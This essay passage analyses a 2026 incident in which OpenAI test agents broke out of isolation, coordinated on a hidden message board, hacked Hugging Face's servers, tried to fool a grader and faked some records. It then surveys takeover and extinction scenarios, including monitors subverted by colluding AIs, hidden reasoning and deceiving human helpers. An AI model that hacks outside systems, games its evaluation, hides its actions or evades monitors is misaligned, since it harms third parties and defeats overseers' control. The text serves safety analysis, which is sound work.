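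## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face: agents that broke into a real company

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for millions of developers, announced that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI, a customer, asked the next day whether its own data was safe. By 20 July OpenAI had evidence that the intruders were its own AI agents, which should have been taking a test on computers cut off from the internet. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI worked this out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

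Most of what outsiders know comes from two reports published on 26 August. OpenAI wrote one. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote the other with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) focuses on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, and why. The three researchers took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI agreed the scope with them and could remove confidential information.

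### A test that many agents couldn't pass

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a security flaw and must turn that flaw into a working attack. The agent proves success by submitting a "flag", a secret string that it should be able to get only by breaking into the program. The instructions said that an agent would fail if it used any flaw except the intended one.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym estimates that agents can't exploit 30–40% of the programs through the intended flaw, and OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

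OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It also let some agents run for far longer than its customers can run them. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that had reduced safeguards during the test.

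From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of these agents. Each was meant to work in isolation, but they could all fetch software from the same internal package store. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded that its task was impossible asked for ideas by creating a folder in the store and putting its request in the folder's name. Other agents found the folder and answered in the same way. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

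By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They got in by using login credentials that people had left exposed online and by exploiting flaws in Hugging Face's software. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and took four private code repositories, more credentials and some internal data.

Together the reports give these dates:

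| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 26 June | Agents in an earlier round of tests gain administrator access to the package store |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity, and they let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds the intrusion and takes the store offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
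| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI gets another alert, stops the tests and connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

Thomas Wolf, a founder of Hugging Face, later said the agents stole no critical data, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. Hugging Face also found no tampering with anything it had published. Still, the agents had working credentials for its databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging, so the damage could have been much worse.

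### What the agents were after

The agents didn't need anything from Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and Wijk and colleagues believe that submitting it would have earned full marks. But the agents had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's grader didn't perform.

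The agents tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, alter their own records and learn how the grader worked. These efforts led to the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents were looking for records of earlier ExploitGym runs that might contain clues about the grader.

Wijk and colleagues judge that understanding the grader was the main motive. They had an AI model read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and label every motive it found. It labelled 97 as interested in the grader, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, and 66 as interested in credentials or computers that the agents could share. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose the grader for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

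OpenAI instead says the agents were looking for solutions online. The two accounts differ partly in emphasis, since an agent might search the same files for solutions and for the grader. But many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so the grader was the more likely target.

The percentages are rough. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the labels in detail, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the labelling, had taken part in the attack. They found the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so it may have made the agents' reasoning look better than it was.

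It is clearer that the agents knew they were breaking the rules. In the transcripts released to the investigators, one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another accepted that the attack was out of bounds, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. These findings count against Fortune's suggestion in July (2026) that the models might not have considered their work cheating. Fortune also quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and he may well be right that the agents didn't want to cause damage.

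The attack has at least three possible explanations: OpenAI made a mistake, the agents pursued an assigned goal by forbidden means, or the agents had an aim of their own.

### OpenAI's mistakes

OpenAI made mistakes. Agents had started leaving one another notes in the package store in May, and an internal team had noticed some of this and some forbidden internet access. OpenAI let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, and restarted testing just two days after discovering that agents had taken over the store. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

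The people in charge of incident response hadn't understood what the message board meant. OpenAI wiped the old board when it rebuilt the store on 6 July. But the research model had been in training while agents were using such boards, and it kept the habit of leaving notes. Two days later, its agents found another way to leave them.

Better safeguards would probably have made a large difference. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also gave its models the instructions and software that come with its commercial programming product, and their tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym fell by more than 99%.

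These mistakes explain how the agents got out and why nobody stopped them sooner, but not why the agents attacked a company once they could. Agents that reported that the task was impossible and gave up would have done no harm on the same badly protected computers.

### An assigned goal pursued by forbidden means

OpenAI had told the agents to get flags, and they kept trying when the permitted method failed. Their behaviour fits this explanation well. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents could also become more likely to join the board and the attack as their tasks got harder and they spent longer reasoning.

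The agents' interest in Hugging Face depended on whether it seemed useful for the test. One agent, which organised much of the work on fooling the grader, hoped that Hugging Face's network might connect to the programs in ExploitGym. It sent other agents to look, and when they found no connection, it seemed to lose interest. An agent that wanted to damage Hugging Face, or to keep control of its servers, would have had no reason to stop there. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* describes the company as a shortcut rather than a target.

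OpenAI also found that it had rewarded similar behaviour in training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way into where the original was stored, copied it and got the reward. Another agent had to set a particular time on a post on a practice social media site, although the site had no way to do this. It took control of the computer it was running on and changed the time from there. This kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model.

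This is reward hacking, as in the training experiments, but here the cheating reached another company's servers. It also resembles what the power-seeking argument predicts. The agents collected credentials, internet access and administrator rights because these would help with whatever they tried next. They could do this without any ambition to control computers, just as the museum's agent had a reason to disable its off switch without fearing death.

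"Assigned goal" is a little generous to the agents, though. OpenAI had asked them to exploit one specific flaw in one program and told them that nothing else would count. They pursued a passing grade instead, an aim OpenAI had not intended, so they were misaligned even if none of them had a private agenda.

### Signs of an aim of their own

Some agents gave up time, or risked failing their own tasks, to help other agents, so the pursuit of a passing grade doesn't explain everything they did. Several set up programs to send information about the grader to the message board after they had submitted their answers and stopped running, when only other agents could benefit. One agent wrote in its reasoning that this was altruistic.

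Another agent still had a very large budget of computing time when others urged it to end its run for an experiment. It hesitated, then agreed. A third agent had promised to disable its own target program, which would almost certainly make the agent fail, but it tried to put this off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise because the result would "save" hundreds, and it apparently did.

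Nobody at OpenAI had asked for this, and the company had tried to keep the agents apart. The agents' willingness to help the group, which they often called "the collective", is therefore the best evidence that they had some aim beyond their own tasks. However, the AI model found this motive in only 21 of the 100 agents it examined from the busiest hour.

Training is a likely source of the habit. OpenAI had trained its models to share work with other agents through an official tool, and some had occasionally learned to use improvised channels when the tool was switched off. OpenAI thinks the models carried this behaviour over from training. If so, this is a case of goal misgeneralisation, like that of the video-game agent that learned to run to the right instead of to the coin.

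Some sacrifices may also have been less generous than they look. The agent with the large budget believed it had already ruined its chances by seeing the flag too early. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," it wrote. "Sacrifice rational."

Some agents also tried to hide what they did. At least 20% of those studied showed clear interest in tampering with their records, and about 7% faked some entries. The faked entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious tests. The agents' reasoning was nearly always about fooling the grader, with only rare, weak signs of a wish to deceive people. In the clearest examples, agents gave innocent-sounding descriptions to malicious files they sent to Hugging Face. The investigators acknowledge that they might have missed better deceptions.

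The agents showed only a little restraint. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a hacked account, and the agent that proposed it obeyed. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent even considered alerting a human, and no agent alerted one. One agent noticed exposed credentials but decided that reporting them wasn't its job.

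The agents also showed little sign of wanting to survive. Before one risky experiment, a coordinating agent asked the volunteer to accept "permadeath", and the volunteer went ahead. This doesn't fit the popular picture of an AI system that fights to stay on, and it differs from the blackmail experiment, in which some models resisted even a replacement that shared their goal. But it is only weak evidence against the power-seeking argument, because an agent that thinks it can no longer pass has little reason to stay on.

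The agents' pursuit of a passing grade best explains the break-in. OpenAI's mistakes gave them an opportunity, and their habit of cooperating turned what might have been one agent's cheating into an attack by hundreds. This conclusion relies heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal everything that caused their behaviour. Wijk and colleagues also didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse if that had seemed useful.

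Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". One reader replied that the system might simply have been trying very hard to finish its task, and communicated and hid information because that helped. The reader may be right, but this isn't very comforting, since breaking in for the sake of a test score did not make the attack any less harmful to Hugging Face.

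### How often does this happen?

In a similar case in 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. As with OpenAI, people had set up the tests badly, which explains how the models could reach those organisations but not why they broke into them.

The UK AI Security Institute examined 122 test runs in July 2026 and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. These occurred in 10 of the runs (8.2%).

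The one-in-12 figure is not an estimate of how often ordinary uses of an AI agent end this way. Researchers often choose difficult tasks that invite misbehaviour, and they switch off the safeguards that customers get when they want to measure a model's full abilities. Most customers don't ask an agent to hack anything, and most of their tasks are possible.

The safeguards alone could greatly change the rate. If, for illustration, they reduced the Institute's figure by a factor of 100, roughly the reduction OpenAI reported for its own models on ExploitGym, the rate would be about one run in 1,200. At a million such runs a day, more than 800 would still involve unsanctioned actions. Nobody knows whether the same reduction would apply to other models or tasks, so the real number could be much higher or lower.

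Counting runs also works only if each agent behaves independently, and the agents at Hugging Face copied one another. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined in. One agent's discovery can therefore make a rare behaviour very common within a day.

As part of a wider review of its models' activity, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations by late October about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Hugging Face was therefore not the only case, but the count can't be turned into a rate without the number of runs OpenAI reviewed, and it doesn't show how serious each case was.

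### Two pauses and a shelved model

Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI had halted development of its models twice in three months. The first halt followed the disclosure of the Hugging Face attack in July.

The second followed an incident on 20 September. An agent in training was supposed to be offline, but it got around the restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. The response was far quicker than in July, but an agent that can write and run programs in seconds can do a lot in two and a half hours.

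OpenAI announced the second pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing other incidents from the summer. In one, agents working with information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. In another, agents found developer keys and used them to get data from the Department of Education. All the information was public, but OpenAI thought the incidents serious enough to warn the agencies. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI hadn't confirmed this.

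Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research computers. They found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws and found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

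That last assurance comes from OpenAI itself. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but the two groups hadn't verified the repairs.

OpenAI also gave up its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes went ahead without asking permission, used outside tools when this wasn't safe and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope, as Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports. (It was not the model in the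 September incident.)

Jain described a choice between making a model more persistent and preventing it from taking unauthorised actions. Customers want an agent that keeps going when a task gets difficult. The research model behind the July attack was persistent in this way, and it broke into another company's servers. OpenAI caught the problem in GPT-6.1 Astra before release, which suggests that testing can work when a model misbehaves often enough for its developers to see it.

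### How far this was from a catastrophe

There is no evidence that anyone wanted to harm Hugging Face. OpenAI set the agents a hacking test, but it assigned them other targets and told them to use only the intended flaws. So the attack can't count as misuse, unlike GTG-1002's spying campaign. It shows that AI agents can harm a real company without anyone directing them to, but not that they could cause a catastrophe.

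The agents' aim came from a legitimate instruction. Training had apparently taught them to care more about passing than about how they passed, and to help other agents even when nobody asked them to. There is no good evidence that they had a lasting goal of gaining power over people.

People noticed the attack and stopped it, but late. Hugging Face's security team saw many simultaneous attempts to break in, some of them clumsy, and soon realised that this wasn't an ordinary human attacker. The team tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards hindered the work, so it switched to a model it could run and adapt itself. The team locked the agents out on 13 July. OpenAI didn't stop the tests until 19 July, and by then agents had also gained high-level access to parts of OpenAI's own research network.

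The attack was small compared with the catastrophes that people worry about. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests damage near the $1.4 billion at which Stix and colleagues start using the term loss of control, and in September Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in November that he considered the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI "close to zero", according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). That is his personal judgement, and the probability of such a catastrophe can't be worked out from the much smaller attack on his company.

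The agents also depended on OpenAI's computers and budget to keep running. Early on 12 July many of them, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process had shut them down. The attack soon faded. But on 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code that the earlier ones had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access.

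Finally, OpenAI could switch the agents off once it knew what they were doing, and its report describes no agent that resisted shutdown or tried to copy its own weights to another computer. The agents had mostly used their skill at concealment to try to deceive a grader that wasn't there. A system that used the same skill against its human overseers, and could keep running on computers its developer didn't control, would be much harder to stop.

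## Whether an AI could cause a catastrophe without willing human helpers

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could switch them off. An AI system with an unintended aim could cause a catastrophe only if it could avoid being switched off and could affect the physical world. Two detailed stories describe how an AI might do both.

### Two routes to a takeover

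Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, tell the first story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable and sets it hard mathematical problems. AI in Context, which made a video about the book, quotes the details in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sable runs on 200,000 processors for sixteen hours and has as many thoughts as a person could have in about 14,000 years. It reasons in long strings of numbers instead of words, and an alarm that worked on earlier models fails to go off. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but doesn't, because a proof would attract attention.

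Sable then steals its own weights and runs a copy that nobody monitors. According to Kraus's summary in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), it goes on to get access to biology laboratories, start a pandemic, improve itself into a superintelligence and invent microscopic factories that copy themselves. Finally it covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) reports that Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI might at first pay, persuade or blackmail people into acting for it, and only later control infrastructure and robots directly.

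The second story, AI 2027, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is much more about politics. A fictional company called OpenBrain trains Agent-4, which ends up aiming to continue its research and gain influence, because perfect honesty did not score best in training. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4. When staff ask about this work, Agent-4 gives needlessly confusing explanations. OpenBrain uses older agents as monitors, but they are either too weak to understand Agent-5 or secretly cooperating with it.

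Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to politicians and generals. It convinces the US military that China is building terrifying weapons, while in Beijing, China's AIs make the same argument about the US. Both governments create special zones where people who have lost their jobs earn high salaries building robot factories. On the American side, Agent-5 directs every detail. By the end of 2028, the factories make a million robots a month. The two countries then agree to replace their AIs with a joint successor, which inherits the unintended aims of both. In mid-2030 it kills everyone because people are in its way.

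AI 2027 also has an ending in which OpenBrain goes back to a weaker model and learns to align its successors. A small committee then controls an obedient superintelligence and happens to use it fairly well. The same abilities could therefore give control to the AI itself or to whoever directs it.

Both takeover routes need:

- an aim that nobody intended
- concealment until people can no longer stop the system
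- resources, such as computers and money
- influence over the physical world
- a way to keep running without human maintenance

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the US policy research organisation RAND Corporation, started from the opposite view. His team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. He explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he then worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to prove this wrong. RAND published their report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2025.

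They considered three threats:

- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter.
- **Pandemics.** A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI might manage something even deadlier, but it would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
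- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** People could survive ordinary climate change by moving, if necessary as far as the poles. Much more potent gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but an AI would have to organise their production on an industrial scale without anyone stopping it.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusions about three threats. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They couldn't tell whether the pandemic scenario was a likely extinction risk, but couldn't rule it out. They called the heating scenario "a true extinction threat", although they didn't know what AI would contribute to it. They also thought the threats could combine, because a society that had barely survived one disaster would be less able to survive the next.

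The team concluded that an AI would have to meet four conditions to wipe out humanity. It would have to adopt the goal of causing extinction, control the necessary physical systems, both get people to help it and hide what it was doing, and keep running without people to maintain it. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI that meets all four, perhaps by accident.

An AI could meet RAND's first condition without hating people or valuing their deaths for their own sake. In AI 2027, the joint successor kills people to make more room for its factories, which would satisfy the condition.

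MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) goes further and describes extinction as a mere side effect. If an AI built machines that copied themselves very quickly, their waste and heat could make the Earth uninhabitable within months, much as builders destroy the crabgrass on a construction site without caring about it. RAND's claim that extinction must be intentional covers only the three threats it studied. But an AI would need enormous industrial power before it could kill everyone this way, so this possibility makes the first condition less important and the second and fourth more important.

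The fourth condition mostly rules out a hasty attack. If an AI killed the people who ran the power stations before it had replacements for them, it would soon lose power and stop running. In AI 2027, the AIs wait until they have robots to do this work. RAND's study is therefore good evidence that killing everyone would be very difficult for an AI that depended on people, but it tells us much less about an AI that waited until it no longer needed them.

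### When people help without knowing it

Both stories involve human labour. People build the robot factories in AI 2027, and the AIs in Yudkowsky and Soares's account may need people to act for them at first. Whether this counts as "human help" depends on what the helpers know and want.

An accomplice knows that the AI plans to overpower humanity and helps it anyway, perhaps out of hatred or because he thinks it should rule. Someone the AI blackmails into copying a file knows that something is wrong, but not what the file is for. A laboratory technician may think she is filling an ordinary customer's order. The generals in AI 2027 know they are dealing with an AI, but believe it is on their side.

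An AI's plan that relied on deceived people would have no willing helpers, because those people would not want the catastrophe. If a man tricks a nurse into giving a patient poison, the man is the murderer, although the nurse gave the injection. Similarly, the operators of GTG-1002 lied to Claude to get it to attack companies, and nobody thinks this made the spying Claude's idea. A catastrophe that an AI caused by deceiving people would count against the view that misuse is the only danger, because no person would have wanted the result.

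Deceived helpers make a plan easier to stop, because any of them might become suspicious and alert the authorities. Suppose an AI needs 100 helpers, and each has an independent 1% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one of them alerts the authorities is then about 63%. The AI could reduce this risk by giving each person a small task that looked harmless, as GTG-1002 did with Claude. If each person's chance of alerting the authorities fell to 0.01%, the overall chance would be about 1%.

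In the AI 2027 scenario, the AIs mostly avoid the risk that human workers will expose them. Everyone can see the factories, and governments approve of them. Only the AIs' aim is secret, so a worker who reported what he was building would tell the authorities nothing new.

RAND's team thought that an AI would need either human assistance or generally capable robots to spread a disease. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on dangers to humanity's survival, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that an AI could steal money electronically from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and use it to hire people. People who take the money without knowing the plan aren't accomplices, but someone who suspects mass murder and takes it anyway comes close to being one, and such a case would combine misuse with the AI's own goals.

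### How much of this can present systems do?

The evidence is strongest for the early steps. Training has produced aims that nobody intended, and the July 2026 agents tried to hide their cheating from a grader. However, there is little sign of a lasting aim to gain power.

Sable avoids detection partly by reasoning in numbers that people can't read, which today's most powerful models can't do, according to AI in Context. AI in Context thinks more capable versions of present technology might be dangerous enough, so Sable reasons in words in its version of the story. But developers can monitor words. Kraus suggests having cheap, fast models continuously check an AI's memories, emails and other output for signs of malice. In the happier ending of AI 2027, a change to readable reasoning lets researchers catch misalignment as it emerges. This defence would weaken if training taught a model to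 leave its plans out of its written reasoning, as it has in some experiments.

Breaking into computers is the step with the most direct evidence, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and Anthropic's three cases. Meta also disclosed in early August 2026 that one of its models had found ways around another company's security, according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*. However, people had disabled some of the models' safeguards in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. None of these incidents tested whether an AI could keep control of hacked computers for months while their owners tried to remove it.

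The evidence that a system could copy itself and survive elsewhere is much weaker, and Uuk and colleagues rated it only "speculative". Even after copying its weights, a large model would need many expensive processors and someone to pay for the electricity, and the owner of the processors may notice that something is using them.

An AI might at least be able to get money. AI Frontiers describes Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on the social network X. The model asked for funds to rent a server, and in 2025 it held more than $50 million in cryptocurrency donated by its audience. This shows that people will give money to an AI, but not that an AI could spend it on a secret project.

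The danger from persuasion is easier to underestimate. AI 2027 deliberately avoids assuming that a superintelligence could talk anybody into anything. Its Agent-5 is extremely good at ordinary lobbying, and AI 2027 says its story would still work if Agent-5 were only as good as a typical corporate lobbyist. Uuk and colleagues graded dangerous persuasion only "weakly plausible", but this scenario doesn't require much of it, because the officials already want to believe that the AI is safe and fear China more than they fear it.

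Researchers have tested AI blackmail mainly on a fictional executive. Those experiments show that some models will threaten people, but not that a real victim would obey instead of calling the police.

The evidence is weakest that an AI could get physical tasks done without willing helpers. In the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, help from mid-2025 models didn't increase the number of novices who completed the core tasks. An AI that had to work through an untrained person would have had the same trouble. A far better model might not, and it could also deceive a trained scientist, but the trial didn't study trained scientists.

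In *Book Review* (2025), his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Scott Alexander says "lol" is now the only reasonable response to the old claim that nobody would be stupid enough to connect a dangerous AI to the internet or let it near a factory. He expects investors to compete to build automated factories. He is right that an AI wouldn't have to break into many of the places it needed, since their owners would give it access. But access to one factory would not give it control of the mines, power stations and chip plants that the factory depends on.

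No present AI system could survive without human maintenance. In AI 2027, an economy run entirely by robots would double in size about once a year. It would take ten years to grow a thousandfold at that rate, so the scenario has it grow faster by converting existing factories and trading with people. The robots would therefore need years of human cooperation before they could do without people.

According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), present systems would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise found only early signs of the relevant abilities. This is fairly reassuring about current models, but many people expect much more capable ones soon.

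### The argument of September 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, The Korea Times reported. He called for the industry to slow down, days after two former Anthropic safety researchers publicly complained that it was neglecting the danger.

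A swarm that controlled the internet would have plenty of computers and money, and enough private information to blackmail many people, but it couldn't repair a power station. Amodei's warning is therefore mostly about the third step, where the evidence is already strongest. The attack on Hugging Face, which 700 agents joined, makes his warning less far-fetched than it would have sounded a year earlier. But breaking into one company is far easier than keeping control of millions of networks while their owners try to get them back.

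Amodei's warning is specific enough that people can check it within a year, but only partly, because if nothing happens, he could say that the extra safeguards worked.

In a CNN report that month, published by Scripps News, people on both sides of the debate discussed how an AI could carry out the physical steps. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who worked on AI 2027, said a much smarter AI could trick somebody into making and releasing a deadly virus, since researchers already ask AI systems which experiments to run. Soares thought an AI might not need a person if it could use an automated laboratory.

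Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, doubted this. He compared the work to building a Lego model without instructions, where one wrong piece or step out of order ruins everything. If it were easy, he said, designing drugs would be easy too. He also pointed out that anyone can find plans for chemical weapons online, but such weapons are rare because laws, police and controls on supplies work well.

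Xing's point about practical difficulty is convincing for present systems and for anything only slightly better than a human expert. It is less convincing for a superintelligence, which by definition would be better than the people who now design drugs. His point about the law is also limited, because laws work partly because criminals fear prison and have trouble finding competent helpers. An AI might have neither problem, though controls on supplies would still hinder it.

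MIRI thinks speed would overcome many of these obstacles. It imagines a superintelligence as at least equal to a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people do, and so do about two hundred years of thinking each week. MIRI admits that experiments wouldn't speed up as much. It expects such a system to do most of its testing in simulations, as designers of space probes do, and to favour tiny machines that work quickly. Kraus accepts that this could save a great deal of time, but thinks that inventing microscopic self-copying factories might still be very hard, especially for a system only moderately more capable than people.

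Nuclear weapons are harder to reach than many stories suggest. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told CNN that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet. She gave the example of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, which had to enter on a USB drive. Her example also shows that the safety of a disconnected system depends on the people who carry things into it. Soares replied that he is worried about an AI that starts with almost nothing and develops its own nuclear weapons or something more advanced, not about one that takes existing weapons.

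If a critic shows that one route to catastrophe is blocked, someone who predicts catastrophe can always reply that a superintelligence would find another. Khlaaf compares predictions of doom to religious arguments because of replies like this. She said of scientific claims, "You need to be able to prove or disprove them."

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we can expect a superintelligence to win without knowing how, just as we can predict that the chess program Stockfish will win without predicting its moves. This is a good reason not to demand an exact plan. But people are confident about Stockfish because it has played an enormous number of games under fixed rules, and no superintelligence has a similar record. Chess players also start with the same pieces, whereas in a conflict with an AI, people would start out controlling nearly all the factories, power stations and weapons. A weaker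 player can beat a stronger one who starts with a big enough handicap.

The broad claim that a superintelligence would find some way to win is therefore hard to test in advance, but researchers can test the individual steps. They can measure whether models copy themselves, deceive monitors or persuade people to act against their own interests. If increasingly capable models kept failing at these tasks, both stories would become less likely. Xing wanted policy to be based on a chain of physical evidence, and these tests can provide some of it before a disaster happens.

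### Many attempts and many AIs

MIRI points out that a superintelligence could prepare many takeover attempts at once and would need only one to work. If it made 20 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 64%. However, people can also learn from a failed attempt that the AI is dangerous. If it made the attempts one after another, and each had a 30% chance of exposing the AI and getting it shut down for good, it would have only about a 14% chance of succeeding before it was caught. The real numbers are unknown, but the example shows why it matters a great deal whether people would recognise a failed attempt.

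In the Sable story, intelligence agencies blame human hackers for Sable's cyberattacks, and a plague lasts for years without anybody suspecting an AI. Kraus finds this implausible today, and even less plausible in a future where AIs can solve the hardest problems in mathematics. The July 2026 attack supports him only partly. Hugging Face soon realised that it wasn't dealing with an ordinary human attacker, but OpenAI took about a week to connect the attack with its own agents.

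Kraus also thinks a superintelligence might have to defeat billions of other capable AI agents, some of them working for people. In a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two strong competitors only a month behind it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep the other AIs on their side, so the AIs might cooperate with one another instead, as the American and Chinese systems do in AI 2027.

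The agents at Hugging Face cooperated without being asked, but about 95% of them used the same model, so they are weak evidence about what rival companies' systems would do. Kraus adds that imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent most systems from conspiring. That seems right, since even a few loyal systems could report the rest.

### Taking control without killing everyone

RAND's team considered only human extinction and set aside the collapse of society. The Existential Risk Observatory thinks this was the team's main mistake, because conquerors rarely kill all their subjects. Its example is the Netherlands, a country of nine million that surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's population.

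A reader objected that RAND had deliberately chosen a narrow question and that the Observatory was faulting it for not answering a broader one. This is true, but the narrow question leaves out disempowerment, which would also be a catastrophe. The low number of deaths in the Rotterdam comparison doesn't mean that taking over required little force, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and could have bombed more cities. On the other hand, armies from outside eventually freed the Netherlands, and a worldwide takeover would leave nobody outside to do the same.

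Disempowerment requires fewer steps than extinction. An AI would still need an unintended aim, enough concealment to avoid an early shutdown, and influence over the people or machines that enforce decisions. But it wouldn't have to reach isolated communities, and it wouldn't need robots to run the power stations, because people would still be alive to run them. Two of RAND's four conditions, the objective of extinction and the ability to operate without people, therefore do not apply. If the AI later adopted extinction as a goal, it could pursue it without time pressure.

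In the AI 2027 scenario, people last have a plausible chance of controlling their own future in December 2027, about two and a half years before the killing starts. There is no robot army at that point. Agent-5 has great influence because officials trust its advice, and it has been subverting the monitoring system meant to catch it.

An AI that took over this early would still depend on people to keep its computers running, so they could resist by refusing to work, or by cutting the power if they knew where. But they would first have to realise that they had lost control and agree to act together, while their hospitals and banks relied on the AI and it was advising their leaders. In AI 2027, most people never realise they have lost control, because their lives keep getting better and the AI hasn't done anything they would recognise as an attack.

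## The view that people would stay in charge

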